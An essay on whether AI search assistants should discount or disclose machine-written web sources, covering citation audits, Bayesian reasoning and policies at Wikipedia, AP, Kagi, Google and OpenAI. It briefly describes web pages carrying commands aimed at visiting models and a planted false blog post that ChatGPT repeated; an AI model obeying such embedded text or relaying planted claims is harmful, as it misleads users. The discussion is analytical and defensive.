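# Should AI assistants discount or disclose machine-written sources?

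## How machine-written pages come to be cited by AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions in prose and link to web pages they have searched for. Language models wrote some of those pages too. Tian's *Second-Hand Hallucinations* describes a 2024 Perplexity search for Vietnam's floating markets. The answer featured the market at Cai Be, which closed permanently with the Covid-19 pandemic. The page behind the answer contained the same mistake, and a detector (software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it) rated the page as entirely AI-generated. Another search, for cultural festivals in Kyoto, drew on a single LinkedIn article that the detector also marked as AI-generated. Tian's company, GPTZero, sells the detector, and assistants have changed a good deal since 2024. But it is still possible for a model to write an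 error, a website to publish it, and an assistant to repeat it with a link.

The assistant could have discounted the Cai Be page, which means giving it less weight than an otherwise similar source, or none. It could have disclosed, which means telling the traveller that the page was, or probably was, machine-written. It could have done both, or it could have ignored who wrote the page and looked for evidence that the market was open.

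### From the question to the link

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The system first turns the question into several narrower searches. A retriever then finds pages that match, ranks them and passes the best ones to a language model, which reads the text and writes a summary with links. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation.

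Most of this process is hidden, but some companies' programming interfaces expose part of it. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used OpenAI's interface to record how GPT-5.4 nano, a small ChatGPT model, handled 651 questions about home internet service in the United States. They ran the questions 13 times, up to October 2026.

The model split each question into about four keyword-style searches. It kept 43% of the user's words and often added terms the user had not typed, such as the current year (in 23% of searches) or a brand name (in 28%). Two runs of the same question on the same day shared 2.7% of their searches and 15% of their cited pages, so two people who ask the same question may well get different sources.

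Those searches returned an average of 26 pages per question in one ranked list. The ranking depended more on meaning than on exact keywords. Of the retrieved pages, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches, though about half came from websites that did appear there. An assistant therefore may not benefit from whatever Google does to push bad pages down its own results.

Of the 26 pages, the model cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of the list and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Some of that gap is due to order alone. When Chen and Koudas shuffled the same eight sources, ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last, though Gemini's model showed no such effect. All 22,315 links in the replayed answers went to pages that the search had returned. These are small models answering commercial questions through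 a programming interface, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the apps most people use, but the order of the steps probably does.

A designer who wants to discount machine-written pages can therefore step in at several points, and they are not equivalent:

- At retrieval, a filter can keep the page out altogether. This is thorough, and the reader never learns that it happened.
- At ranking, the system can move the page down. If citation falls off as steeply as in Chen and Koudas's data, a drop of ten places would do most of the work of a ban.
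- During reading and writing, the model can treat the page's claims with more caution, for instance by asserting that a market is open only if a second source agrees. Here the discount can attach to a single claim, where a filter has to accept or reject the whole page.

It is too late to discount a machine-written source when the model is choosing its links. If the assistant drops the link but keeps the sentence, the traveller still goes to Cai Be but can't find out where the advice came from.

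Disclosure, by contrast, has to happen late. It fits most naturally in the wording of the answer or in the link, which could carry a provenance label, a visible mark such as "AI-generated". (Provenance means where a text came from, including who or what wrote it and which earlier sources it rests on.) An earlier step has to establish how the page was produced, and the system has to keep that information with the page until the answer is written. If a filter removes a page at retrieval, the assistant can't label it, so a designer who wants both to discount and to disclose machine-written pages has to rank them lower without removing them.

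Labels on links also miss part of what goes into an answer. In the replays, 23 of the 26 pages never got a link, and readers can't tell whether any of them shaped the wording. Chen and Koudas also found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand the question had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand. The model can name a brand from memory, in which case there is no link to label.

### What counts as machine-written

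A machine-written source is a page whose text a language model produced wholly or mostly. Pages range from those a person wrote entirely to those a model wrote entirely, perhaps without anyone reading them before publication. Between these is text that a person wrote and a model edited, usually called mixed text. The edits can range from correcting commas to rewriting whole paragraphs.

For *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, Ong (2025) ran a detector over about 500,000 pages cited in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The detector classed 3.6% of the pages as pure AI, 8.6% as pure human and the remaining 87.8% as a mixture. Ong works for Ahrefs, which sells both search-marketing tools and the detector, so the size of these figures deserves some suspicion, but they show how much the share of AI content depends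 on the cut-off. The share is 3.6% if only pure AI pages count, 11.5% if pages with more than 70% AI text are included, 36.2% if the cut-off is 40%, and 91.4% if any detected AI text counts. Anyone who discounts or labels "AI content" has to choose a cut-off, and a reader who sees the label won't know which one was used.

Authorship is also separate from accuracy. According to Search Engine Journal, Thomas Germain of the BBC spent 20 minutes in February 2026 writing a blog post about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that never happened. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his claims to people who asked. Because a person wrote the post, an assistant that screened only for machine authorship would have had no reason to discount it.

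Whether a source is independent is a separate question from whether it is machine-written or accurate. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI, and heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that its content has appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Claude. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, relays a finding by the fact-checkers at PolitiFact that Grokipedia articles often originate almost entirely from Wikipedia. If such an article copies a correct date from Wikipedia, an assistant that cites both has shown the reader one source twice, even though the date is accurate. The same is true when a person copies from Wikipedia.

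Machine authorship might still be a useful warning sign of error or copying. Whether it is, and how strong a sign, has to be measured because it doesn't follow from the definition.

### How often assistants cite machine-written pages

To count the machine-written pages that AI assistants cite, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, used a script to enter 712 questions in English into the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT (with search switched on), Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 257 questions on health and 175 on politics came from Search Arena, a collection of questions people asked search-enabled chatbots in the spring of 2025. Examples include whether two medicines, Zofran and bisacodyl, can be taken together, and who the US ambassador to Israel was. Search Arena had nothing suitable on the environment, so the other 280 questions came from a climate chatbot whose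 users, in 2023, were mostly in France. The researchers dropped questions that concerned only countries other than the United States.

Allaham and Diakopoulos got 2,848 answers, 91% of which contained links. The links led to 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. They could extract readable text from 19,154 of those pages, or 73%. The others included PDFs, videos, images and pages that had disappeared. Pangram, a commercial detector, rated 3,056 of the readable pages, or 16%, as "highly likely" (2,916) or "likely" (140) to be AI-generated. That count leaves out 283 pages it rated "possibly AI". Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16% as a lower bound because Pangram missed about three in ten articles in a test on sites that journalists had linked to AI content.

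The four assistants differed a lot:

| Assistant | Pages cited | Judged machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27% |
| Gemini | 5,637 | 782 | 14% |
| Perplexity | 5,168 | 472 | 9% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7% |

These shares are calculated from the counts in the paper. Its text gives slightly higher figures for three of the assistants (27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini and 9.4% for Perplexity), and one of its tables swaps the totals for Gemini and Perplexity, which would change each share by about a point. Neither difference changes the order. More importantly, "pages cited" includes pages whose text could not be read, so the table understates the machine-written share for an assistant that links to many PDFs.

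Exposure also depends on how many pages an assistant links to. The machine-written share of ChatGPT's links was half of Gemini's, but ChatGPT linked to nearly twice as many pages. An answer from either one therefore linked to about one machine-written page on average, while an answer from Copilot linked to more than two.

Health had the highest share of flagged pages. Pangram flagged 1,408 of the 8,640 pages cited on health (16.3%), 1,633 of 12,252 on the environment (13.3%) and 592 of 5,375 on politics (11.0%). The paper's introduction ranks the environment first, which is true of the number of flagged pages but not of their share. Here too, the denominators include unread pages, which lowers the shares, and flagged pages count once for each assistant that cited them, which raises the shares slightly. Copilot on health is the extreme case, with 655 of 2,072 pages flagged, nearly a third,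 compared with 200 of 3,121 for ChatGPT on the same topic.

Some of these sites appear to be entirely machine-written. Pangram flagged all 62 readable pages from iere.org, all 41 from biologyinsights.com and all 28 from factually.co, whose homepage describes the site as an "AI-powered research tool". A blocklist could deal with those. But Pangram also flagged 61 of 520 pages from Reddit, 35 of 78 from the *Times of India*, 44 of 1,078 from PubMed Central (the US government's archive of biomedical papers) and 15 of 1,180 from Wikipedia. Nobody would want to block these sites over a minority of their pages. The 35 sites with the most flagged pages accounted for only a quarter of all flagged pages. The rest came from some 1,700 other domains, most of which contributed a single page.

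Pages on trusted institutions' websites may also be machine-written spam. Slashdot's *Abandoned Subdomains from Major Institutions Hijacked for AI-Generated Spam* summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media into spammers who took over abandoned subdomains belonging to Nvidia, Stanford University, the US broadcaster NPR and the US government's vaccines.gov. They posted more than 62,000 articles on Nvidia's alone. Some of the spam reached Google's AI Overviews.

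Allaham and Diakopoulos manually checked 200 of the audit's flagged pages for any statement that AI had helped write them, and found none. On this evidence, an assistant can't rely on such statements to tell readers which sources are machine-written. It would need a detector or a record of origin, which most pages lack today.

The audit does not establish how much each page contributed to the answer that cited it, or whether the page was accurate. The 16% figure is roughly consistent with a finding by the marketing agency Graphite, which used a different detector and judged 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity to be AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. However, Graphite looked only at articles and lists, and set its threshold at half the text.

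### How much of the web is machine-written

An AI assistant can cite only pages it can find, and machine-written pages cost almost nothing to make. ProPublica reporters investigating a company whose phone numbers all failed to work traced its website to an AI site builder that costs $2.99 a month. The company that sells the builder promises customers on its homepage that they will "appear on Google and AI search automatically".

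A reasonable recent estimate for new pages is about a third. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the non-profit Pew Research Center, sampled English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the July 2026 sample, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those may not be typical. The study also set a low threshold, counting any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), so the figure includes a lot of mixed text. Pew has no commercial interest in the result, but the detector came from Pangram, which sells AI detection.

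Graphite's estimate is higher. It says about half of new English-language articles and lists are machine-written, a share that has been steady since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite also says that AI content is often as good as human writing or better, though as a digital marketing agency it has an obvious reason to favor that conclusion.

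Across all English pages in Pew's July sample, the share was 10%, because older pages bring the total down. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger share in the same archive a month later, at 24% of all pages with enough text to judge and 32.8% of those only in English. This university team used the same Pangram model as Pew, plus a second detector for English pages. But they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and they corrected for both human pages wrongly flagged and machine-written pages missed. Pew reported the uncorrected share of flagged pages. Even with these differences in method, a threefold gap between two careful studies of English pages makes any single percentage look less reliable.

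It also means that the audit's 16% has no obvious baseline. The figure is above Pew's 10% for the English web but below every estimate for new pages, so experiments are needed to tell whether assistants prefer machine-written text.

There is firmer evidence about how machine-written text is distributed within the web. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves widely linked. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% in the least central group, which is full of small-business and personal sites. The share was about 6% for government and university domains and 29.5% for .com. Zhang and colleagues found that six AI search engines tended to favour less popular websites than Google and Bing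 do, and that 37% of all the domains in their study appeared only in the AI engines' results. Given both findings, assistants would encounter a fair amount of machine-written text just by drawing on less popular sites, even if they had no preference for it. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it fits the many one-page sites in the audit.

The traveller's problem is common, and people who have thought about it disagree about what the assistant should do. Some think it should give machine-written pages less weight, because people may not have checked them, which makes them weaker reasons to believe something. Others think it should ignore authorship and check whether the evidence supports each claim. A third group wants it to disclose which sources are machine-written and let the reader decide how much they count. A fourth wants it to discount copies, whether people or machines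 made them, so that ten pages repeating one original count for little more than one.

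## The case for giving machine-written sources less weight

People who want assistants to discount machine-written sources start from cases where the assistant can't check a claim against a better source. Suppose a travel page lists the market at Cai Be as open. If the assistant can open an official notice that the market has closed, it makes no difference who wrote the page. Often, though, there is no such notice or the search doesn't find it, and the assistant has only the page and whatever it knows about pages of that kind. If text by language models is wrong more often than text by people, then authorship is evidence about whether the market is open, and an assistant that ignores it will give worse answers.

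### How much authorship can change an answer

Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given new evidence, shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the assistant initially thinks a market is as likely to be open as closed. Suppose also, using invented rates, that human-written pages get such questions right 90% of the time and machine-written pages 75% of the time.

In a hypothetical set of 100 open markets and 100 closed ones, each market has one human-written page. These pages correctly list 90 of the open markets as open, but wrongly list 10 of the closed ones as open. Of the 100 "open" listings, 90 are true, so the assistant should be 90% confident in any one of them. If models wrote all the pages, they would list 75 of the open markets and 25 of the closed ones as open, and the assistant should be 75% confident.

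Put as odds, the human-written page multiplies the odds that the market is open by nine (0.9 / 0.1), and the machine-written page multiplies them by three (0.75 / 0.25). This makes it easy to see what happens when the assistant doesn't start from 50%:

| Confidence before reading | After a human-written page | After a machine-written page |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 98.3% |

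Authorship matters a lot for a surprising claim and hardly at all for one that was almost certainly true anyway.

An assistant that ignores authorship in effect treats every page as average. If a third of the pages are machine-written, the average page is right 85% of the time, so the assistant will be 85% confident whoever wrote the page. That is 5 points too low for human-written pages, which are right 90% of the time, and 10 points too high for machine-written ones, which are right 75% of the time. A traveller who would make the trip only if the market was at least 80% likely to be open would go in both cases, even though the market is only 75% likely to be open when the page is machine-written.

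The difference is larger when pages disagree. If a human-written page lists the market as closed and a machine-written page lists it as open, the odds that it is open are three to nine, a 25% chance. An assistant that ignored authorship would put the chance at 50%.

A discount is justified only if machine-written pages are right less often than human-written ones, as in the figures of 75% and 90%. The gap must also remain after the assistant accounts for everything else it knows, such as the website, the topic and the date. If machine-written pages do worse only because many of them are on poor websites, and the assistant already gives those websites less weight, a further discount penalises the same weakness twice. The discount should also be smaller when authorship is uncertain. On these figures, a page that is 80% likely to be machine-written should be right 78% of the time, rather than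 75%.

The argument also doesn't justify a ban. A page that is right 75% of the time is still worth reading, since it raises the assistant's confidence from 50% to 75%. But an assistant links to only a few of the pages it retrieves, so even a small discount can determine which ones it leaves out.

### Good prose used to cost something

Before language models, clear and well-organised prose took education, time and often an editor, so readers could treat it as rough evidence of a competent writer. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with costly signalling theory, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if faking it would take too much effort or money. Competent and incompetent writers then tended to produce visibly different pages, which economists call a separating equilibrium. Now anyone can get smooth prose from a model with almost no effort,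 so an expert's page and a fabricated one can look the same, which is called a pooling equilibrium.

In one experiment, 81 people scored summaries, some grounded in evidence and some fabricated. When they had only the text, they gave the fabricated summaries an average score of 6.28 and the grounded ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. They evidently could not pick out fluent fabrications. To be sure that fluency misled them, we would also need to know how they score fabrications in clumsy prose.

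An assistant should give a page no credit for being well written once it is clear that a model wrote it. This is a discount in the sense that it removes unearned credit. Where the assistant can't tell who wrote a page, polish has lost much of its value as a signal for human-written pages too, so it makes sense to stop rewarding polish on any page.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept the premise about fluency but do not conclude that machine-written text should count for less. They would rather show readers how much evidence supports a text. Their test suggests that this is hard to automate. They had a small model, GPT-4o mini, answer 200 questions, and scored each answer by how well web pages appeared to support its claims. The score separated false answers from true ones no better than chance, partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. The method was crude, since it matched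 capitalised keywords in the top three search results, and a current assistant could do much better. But where checking fails, supporters of the discount can argue that authorship may be some of the best evidence left.

### One publisher can produce thousands of pages

Someone who wants to spread a false claim can use a model to fill a website in an afternoon, instead of writing every page or paying someone else to do it. The spam on Nvidia's hijacked subdomain is an extreme example.

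An assistant that gives each page the same weight rewards this. In the invented example, one machine-written page multiplies the odds by three. If ten of them agree and the assistant treats them as independent, the odds become 59,049 to one, which is nearly certain. But if one publisher had a model produce all ten from a single instruction, together they may be worth no more than one page, in which case the assistant should be only 75% confident.

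Giving each page less weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the assistant lets each page multiply the odds by only two. Ten pages then multiply them by 1,024, and the publisher can always add more. It would help to limit how much one publisher can contribute, however many pages it puts up, or to penalize the whole site. Such a limit would be just as reasonable for a content farm with human writers. Machine authorship matters here because it has made publishing many pages so cheap.

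### Nobody may stand behind the text

A person who writes that the market in Cai Be is open may have visited or phoned to check, and someone can at least ask them how they know. A language model cannot visit the market, and if nobody read the page before it went online, nobody checked the claim or took responsibility for it.

Philosophers disagree about why that should matter. Some think a statement is like a thermometer reading, which should be trusted as far as the instrument's track record supports. On this view, responsibility matters because people who stand to lose a job, a reputation or a lawsuit tend to check what they write. The accuracy figures already reflect that checking, so if an assistant knows that machine-written pages are right 75% of the time, it shouldn't discount them further for lacking an author.

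Others hold the assurance view, on which telling somebody something is like making a promise. The speaker takes responsibility for the truth of the claim and invites the listener to rely on it, and the listener has a right to complain if it turns out to be false. A page that nobody stands behind can't offer this assurance, even if it is right as often as a human-written one. The traveller can still use the page as they would a thermometer, but they aren't taking anyone's word. If this view is correct, there is a reason to treat machine-written pages differently however accurate they prove to be.

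Neither version covers every machine-written page. A stallholder at a floating market might have a model write an English page from her Vietnamese notes. She has seen the market and can answer for what the page says. A newspaper that checks a machine-drafted article before publishing it also takes responsibility for it. Many human-written pages are anonymous, so nobody can be held responsible for them either.

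### Institutions that already discount

Under the June 2026 version of Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which describes the community's norms and is not itself a policy, works created by a language model are not reliable sources. Editors should not cite them unless a reliable outlet with rigorous oversight published them and editors can verify that the outlet checked them for accuracy. Editors also reject most personal blogs and other self-published pages by people, so an unchecked machine-written page gets roughly the same treatment as an unchecked human one.

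The rules for Wikipedia's own articles are stricter. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a discussion among more than 40 editors overwhelmingly supported a ban on machine-generated content in new and existing articles. The earlier guideline had covered only whole articles generated from scratch. Editors may still use a model to refine their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own.

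A Wikipedia editor who is certain, or nearly certain, that a model wrote a passage doesn't have to find a specific error before acting on it. Whoever added the passage has to show that it meets the rules. Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives two reasons that are relevant to assistants. The first is that text that is 90% sound and 10% false would be "a huge problem in an encyclopedia". How much error is acceptable depends on the use, so the same standard might well suit an assistant answering a question about combining medicines but might not suit one suggesting a film. The second is that volunteers shouldn't have to clean up after people who made little effort. This reason applies less well to assistants, because they can check a passage much faster than a volunteer can.

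In a June 2025 copy of its list of sources that editors have often discussed, Wikipedia also rates the "topic pages" on ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's database of academic work, as "generally unreliable". Software assembles those pages from quotations, so they aren't machine-written in the sense of being composed by a language model. But this example shows that an institution can discount a site's automatic pages without discounting the research papers next to them.

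In August 2023, Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* told staff at the Associated Press (AP), the news agency, to treat any output from a generative tool as "unvetted source material" and to apply their editorial judgment and AP's sourcing standards before publishing any information from it. AP's own news report on the rule, carried by Fortune (2023), compared this with the vetting that material from any other news source needs. On that wording, machine-written text has no weight at first but can gain some through vetting. Barrett was more wary of material from outside AP. She encouraged journalists to make sure it was free of AI-generated content, and told them not to use anything whose authenticity they doubted at all.

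AP has since let its journalists use AI for more tasks. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), which summarises a report by Digwatch, lists early-stage research, translation, transcription and document summaries among the permitted uses. A journalist must still review everything the AI produces. An assistant that answers a traveller within seconds has no journalist to do this, so to follow AP's example it would have to check the claim itself or leave it out.

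Kagi, a paid search engine, comes closest to what an assistant's designer would have to build. Its SlopStop system deals with "AI slop", a term common enough that AP's stylebook for journalists gained an entry on it in May 2026. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, gives the meaning as certain kinds of low-quality, mass-produced online content made with AI. Users report pages that they suspect, and Kagi reviews each report, usually within a week. Kagi's *SlopStop* documentation, in a copy from December 2025, sets out what happens next:

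- If a page is AI-generated but most of the site is not, Kagi flags the page and leaves its ranking alone.
- If a site is mostly AI-generated, typically more than 80% of its pages, Kagi flags the whole site and moves it down the results.
- Kagi judges each subdomain separately, so it could mark down a hijacked corner of nvidia.com without touching the rest.
- Images and videos are subject to a stricter rule. Kagi moves each AI-generated one down by default, whatever else the site or channel contains.

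For text, then, the discount applies to publishers rather than single pages, which fits the argument from volume. Kagi's rule would probably lower the ranking of sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit that appear to be entirely machine-written, such as iere.org, but only flag individual pages on Reddit. The rule would be harder to apply to the many sites that supplied just one flagged page, because Kagi would have to assess each site.

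Kagi's test for slop does not match its definition. Kagi's *Introducing SlopStop* (2025) defines slop as deceptive or low-value content created to manipulate rankings or attention, and concedes that not all AI-generated content is harmful. Yet Kagi judges a website by the share of its pages that are AI-generated. This test would flag an accurate, useful site written entirely by a model and miss a site full of deceptive human writing, although Kagi has separate measures against sites stuffed with ads and trackers.

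### When the average is wrong about a page

The useful site that fails Kagi's test illustrates a general objection to discounting by authorship. Discounting a page because a model wrote it means judging it by its group's average, which may be badly wrong for that page. The machine-written pages in the earlier example are right 75% of the time. That average could combine 40% that people checked, which are right 90% of the time, with 60% that nobody checked, which are right only 65% of the time. An assistant that knows only that a model wrote a page will trust the checked pages too little and the unchecked ones too much.

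A Bayesian can accept this and ask for more evidence. If the assistant learns that someone checked the page, it should use the 90% figure and drop the discount. The objection therefore rules out a fixed penalty for machine authorship but doesn't refute the basic argument. It does weaken the idea that authorship matters in itself, because in this example authorship mattered only as a sign of whether someone had checked the page. An unchecked human-written page might deserve the lower figure too.

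Machine authorship is still a useful sign that a page may not have been checked, because checking is hard to see from outside. Any page can include a claim that a medical team reviewed it, and a model can write that claim as easily as the rest of the page. Wikipedia's exception depends on the publisher's reputation for oversight, which is much harder to fake.

Assistants can't entirely avoid judging sources by group averages, either. Although Zhang, Huang and colleagues reject authorship labels, their scoring formula gives a weight of 1.0 to government and university sites, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 to sites such as Reddit and Medium, and 0.5 to everything else. A specialist's careful post on Medium therefore starts with a tenth of the weight of any page on a government site. But an assistant can read a web address with certainty, whereas it usually has to guess at authorship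 with a detector, and some detectors are prone to flag non-native speakers' writing as machine-written. The stallholder's English page could be given less weight for this reason, even though she wrote it without any help.

### What a silent discount hides

Even when an assistant is right to rank a page lower because a model wrote it, the user may get a different or more hesitant answer without learning why. The user may know the site and have good reason to trust it, but has no chance to say so. The site's owner can't contest the decision without knowing about it.

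Supporters of a discount can point out that assistants already make many such decisions. Most retrieved pages never get a link, and explaining each omission would make an answer unreadable. This is a fair reply for judgements that any reader would expect, such as preferring pages on the right topic. It is weaker for a penalty on machine authorship, which many readers wouldn't expect and some would reject.

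A service can discount a source and tell users about it, as Kagi does. Kagi displays its flag beside the result, moves the page down without removing it, and lets any user report that a flag is wrong. If a second review confirms the error, Kagi removes the flag and adjusts the ranking. An assistant could likewise disclose a discount when it changes the answer. For instance, it could tell the traveller that the only page listing the market as open appears to be machine-written and that it found no confirmation.

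An assistant that both discounts a machine-written source and discloses it may lead users to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the assistant has already lowered its confidence in a claim from 90% to 75% because a machine wrote the page. A user who sees the warning might then lower it again for the same reason. The assistant would need to make clear that its stated confidence already accounts for the authorship.

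## The case for ignoring authorship and checking the support

An assistant that discounts machine-written pages, whether silently or openly, starts by asking who wrote each page. Some people think it should start with the evidence instead. Zhang, Huang and colleagues contrast the questions "Who wrote this?" and "What supports this?", and they want tools that help readers with the second. An assistant built on this view would look for evidence behind each claim it meant to use.

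Authorship can be a poor substitute for that evidence. Thomas Germain's hot-dog post was human-written and false, and an assistant that looked for other evidence of the championship would have had good reason to leave the post out. A machine-written page can just as easily be right. Even Allaham and Diakopoulos, whose audit looked for machine-written sources, accept that such text isn't always low quality, though they suggest that assistants might leave it out, particularly where the quality is lower.

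### What is left of authorship after a check

Suppose a machine-written page states that a province's population fell from 412,000 to 398,000 between two censuses, and links to a table on the national statistics office's website. Before opening the table, the assistant has some reason to care who wrote the page, because models sometimes invent numbers. Once it finds both figures in the table, it knows the page reported them correctly, however likely a model was to get them wrong. It can then cite the table directly, so the answer contains no machine-written source to discount or disclose.

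Philosophers call this screening off. One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the thing you want to know. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing extra from the barometer. In symbols, if T means that the claim is true, D is what the primary document shows and A is who wrote the page, then D screens off A when

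P(T | D, A) = P(T | D).

This holds exactly in the census example, because the page took its figures from the table and has no information of its own. If the page does have separate information, authorship still counts for something, though usually not much. The invented rates from the Bayesian argument for a discount show how much. Suppose again that the market is as likely to be open as closed and that a page lists it as open, but this time a separate check agrees:

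| Check that agrees with the page | Confidence if a person wrote the page | Confidence if a model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% |
| A rough check, right 80% of the time | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| An official notice, right 99% of the time | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The official notice shrinks the gap from 15 points to about 0.2. If the notice contradicts the page by listing the market as closed, the chance that the market is open is 8% with a human-written page and 3% with a machine-written one, so the traveller should stay away in both cases. A rough check leaves a gap of 5 points, which could still matter for a question about medicines. The table also assumes that the page and the check go wrong independently. If the check is a directory that copied its listing from the page, it provides no additional evidence.

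A check also covers only what the assistant compares. The population page might add that young people left for the capital, which a table of totals can't confirm. Or the page might leave out a note that the statistics office later revised the second figure. Every number would then match the table, but the reader would still be misled. A defender of checking can fairly answer that the assistant should read the notes and look for a newer version, but that turns a comparison of two numbers into a small piece of research.

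### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics written in Lean is the clearest case of screening off. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or models write theorems and proofs as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If a model writes a ten-thousand-line proof that nobody reads and the kernel accepts it, mathematicians have as much reason to believe the theorem as if a colleague had written the proof.

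The kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one somebody had in mind. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and n − (n + 1) = 0 is a theorem for every natural number n, although on paper the answer is −1. Somebody has to read the statement, look up the definitions it uses and make sure that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms. After that they can skip the proof. If a model also wrote the statement, that is a reason for care until somebody has made these checks.

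Hardly anything on the web besides a Lean proof contains all the support its claims need. A page about Cai Be, for example, can't establish that the market is open, however much text it has, so the assistant needs evidence from outside the page.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said the idea for benzene's ring structure came from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of experiments, so the unreliability of daydreams is no objection to it. Likewise, if a census figure written by a chatbot matches the census, the chatbot's authorship is no objection to the figure.

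A claim's origin is a fair reason to doubt it when the origin is connected to accuracy and nobody has better evidence. If Kekulé had offered only his daydream as support for the ring structure of benzene, chemists would have been right to disregard it. It is no fallacy to doubt a witness's account of a robbery because the witness was in another city at the time.

Philosophers distinguish an undercutting defeater, which removes a reason for believing something, from a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the opposite. If a fortune-teller tells a traveller that the market is open, the traveller hasn't learned whether it is open or closed. Machine authorship can likewise undercut a page's claims, to a degree that depends on how often models get such things wrong. It would be evidence for the opposite only if machine-written pages were wrong more often than right. So an assistant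 reasons badly if it concludes that a page is false because a model wrote it, but it can reasonably conclude that one unchecked machine-written page is not enough to send somebody on a long trip.

### Google's rules for AI content

Google (2023) similarly advised website publishers to aim for original, high-quality pages "however content is produced". Google published a newer guidance page in May 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Docs On Using AI Generative Content & AI Search Features* (2025). In it, Google describes generative AI as particularly useful for researching a topic and adding structure to original content, but warns that using it to generate many pages without adding value for users may violate its spam policy on "scaled content abuse".

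Google gives more detail in its instructions to quality raters, the outside reviewers who score search results when it tests ranking changes. The instructions describe generative AI as a helpful tool that people can also misuse, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. They define scaled content abuse by its purpose, which is to benefit the website's owner and not to help users, as quoted by Search Engine Journal. Raters should give such pages the "Lowest" score "no matter how they are created", as quoted by O'Toole on a marketing company's site. A rater who strongly suspects such abuse after looking at several pages should give that score even without knowing whether a model was involved.

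Another instruction, quoted by Search Engine Journal, does mention AI. It reserves the Lowest score for pages whose main content is all or almost all copied, paraphrased, reposted or AI-generated, with next to no effort, originality or added value. Listing AI generation with copying is hardly neutral, but under this wording, being AI-generated isn't enough to give a page the Lowest score. A page that a model wrote in ten seconds took very little effort, but the rule doesn't apply if the page offers visitors something they wouldn't find elsewhere.

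Unlike Kagi's test, this one gives raters no reason to mark down an accurate, useful site just because a model wrote all of it. But raters' scores, even a Lowest, don't directly affect a page's ranking. The test for mass-produced pages is about value to visitors, which is only loosely connected to whether a particular claim is true. An original, helpful page can still have the wrong population figure. Google also asks publishers to focus on accuracy, but an assistant would still have to check the figure before relying on it.

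Google accepts that readers have some interest in authorship. It suggests that publishers explain how they used automation, and it requires shops that list products through its Merchant Center to label AI-generated titles and descriptions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from "reliable sources" in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. An assistant that isn't confident enough should use a tool to find out more, hedge (for example, with "If my sources are correct"), or explain that it can't give a confident answer. OpenAI considers this especially important when a mistake could cause real harm. These instructions leave open whether machine authorship should count against a source's reliability.

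In the same edition, OpenAI writes that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". This line is about commands, such as text on a page that tells visiting models to add a certain link to their answers. The assistant should treat that text as information and not obey it. The line could easily be misread as advice to disbelieve a web page about opening hours.

An example in the Spec shows how hard it is to decide what counts as good support. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant searches the web and reports about 6,972,807 people as of January 2025, citing the statistics site Worldometer, which bases its figure on United Nations data. In the answer OpenAI rejects, the assistant gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 national census, and OpenAI comments that this knowledge is probably out of date. But the first number is 14% higher, and countries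 rarely grow that much in two or three years, so the census and the UN estimates probably conflict. An assistant that checked carefully would open both sources and tell the user about the conflict, and knowing whether a person or a model wrote the Worldometer page would not help it do so.

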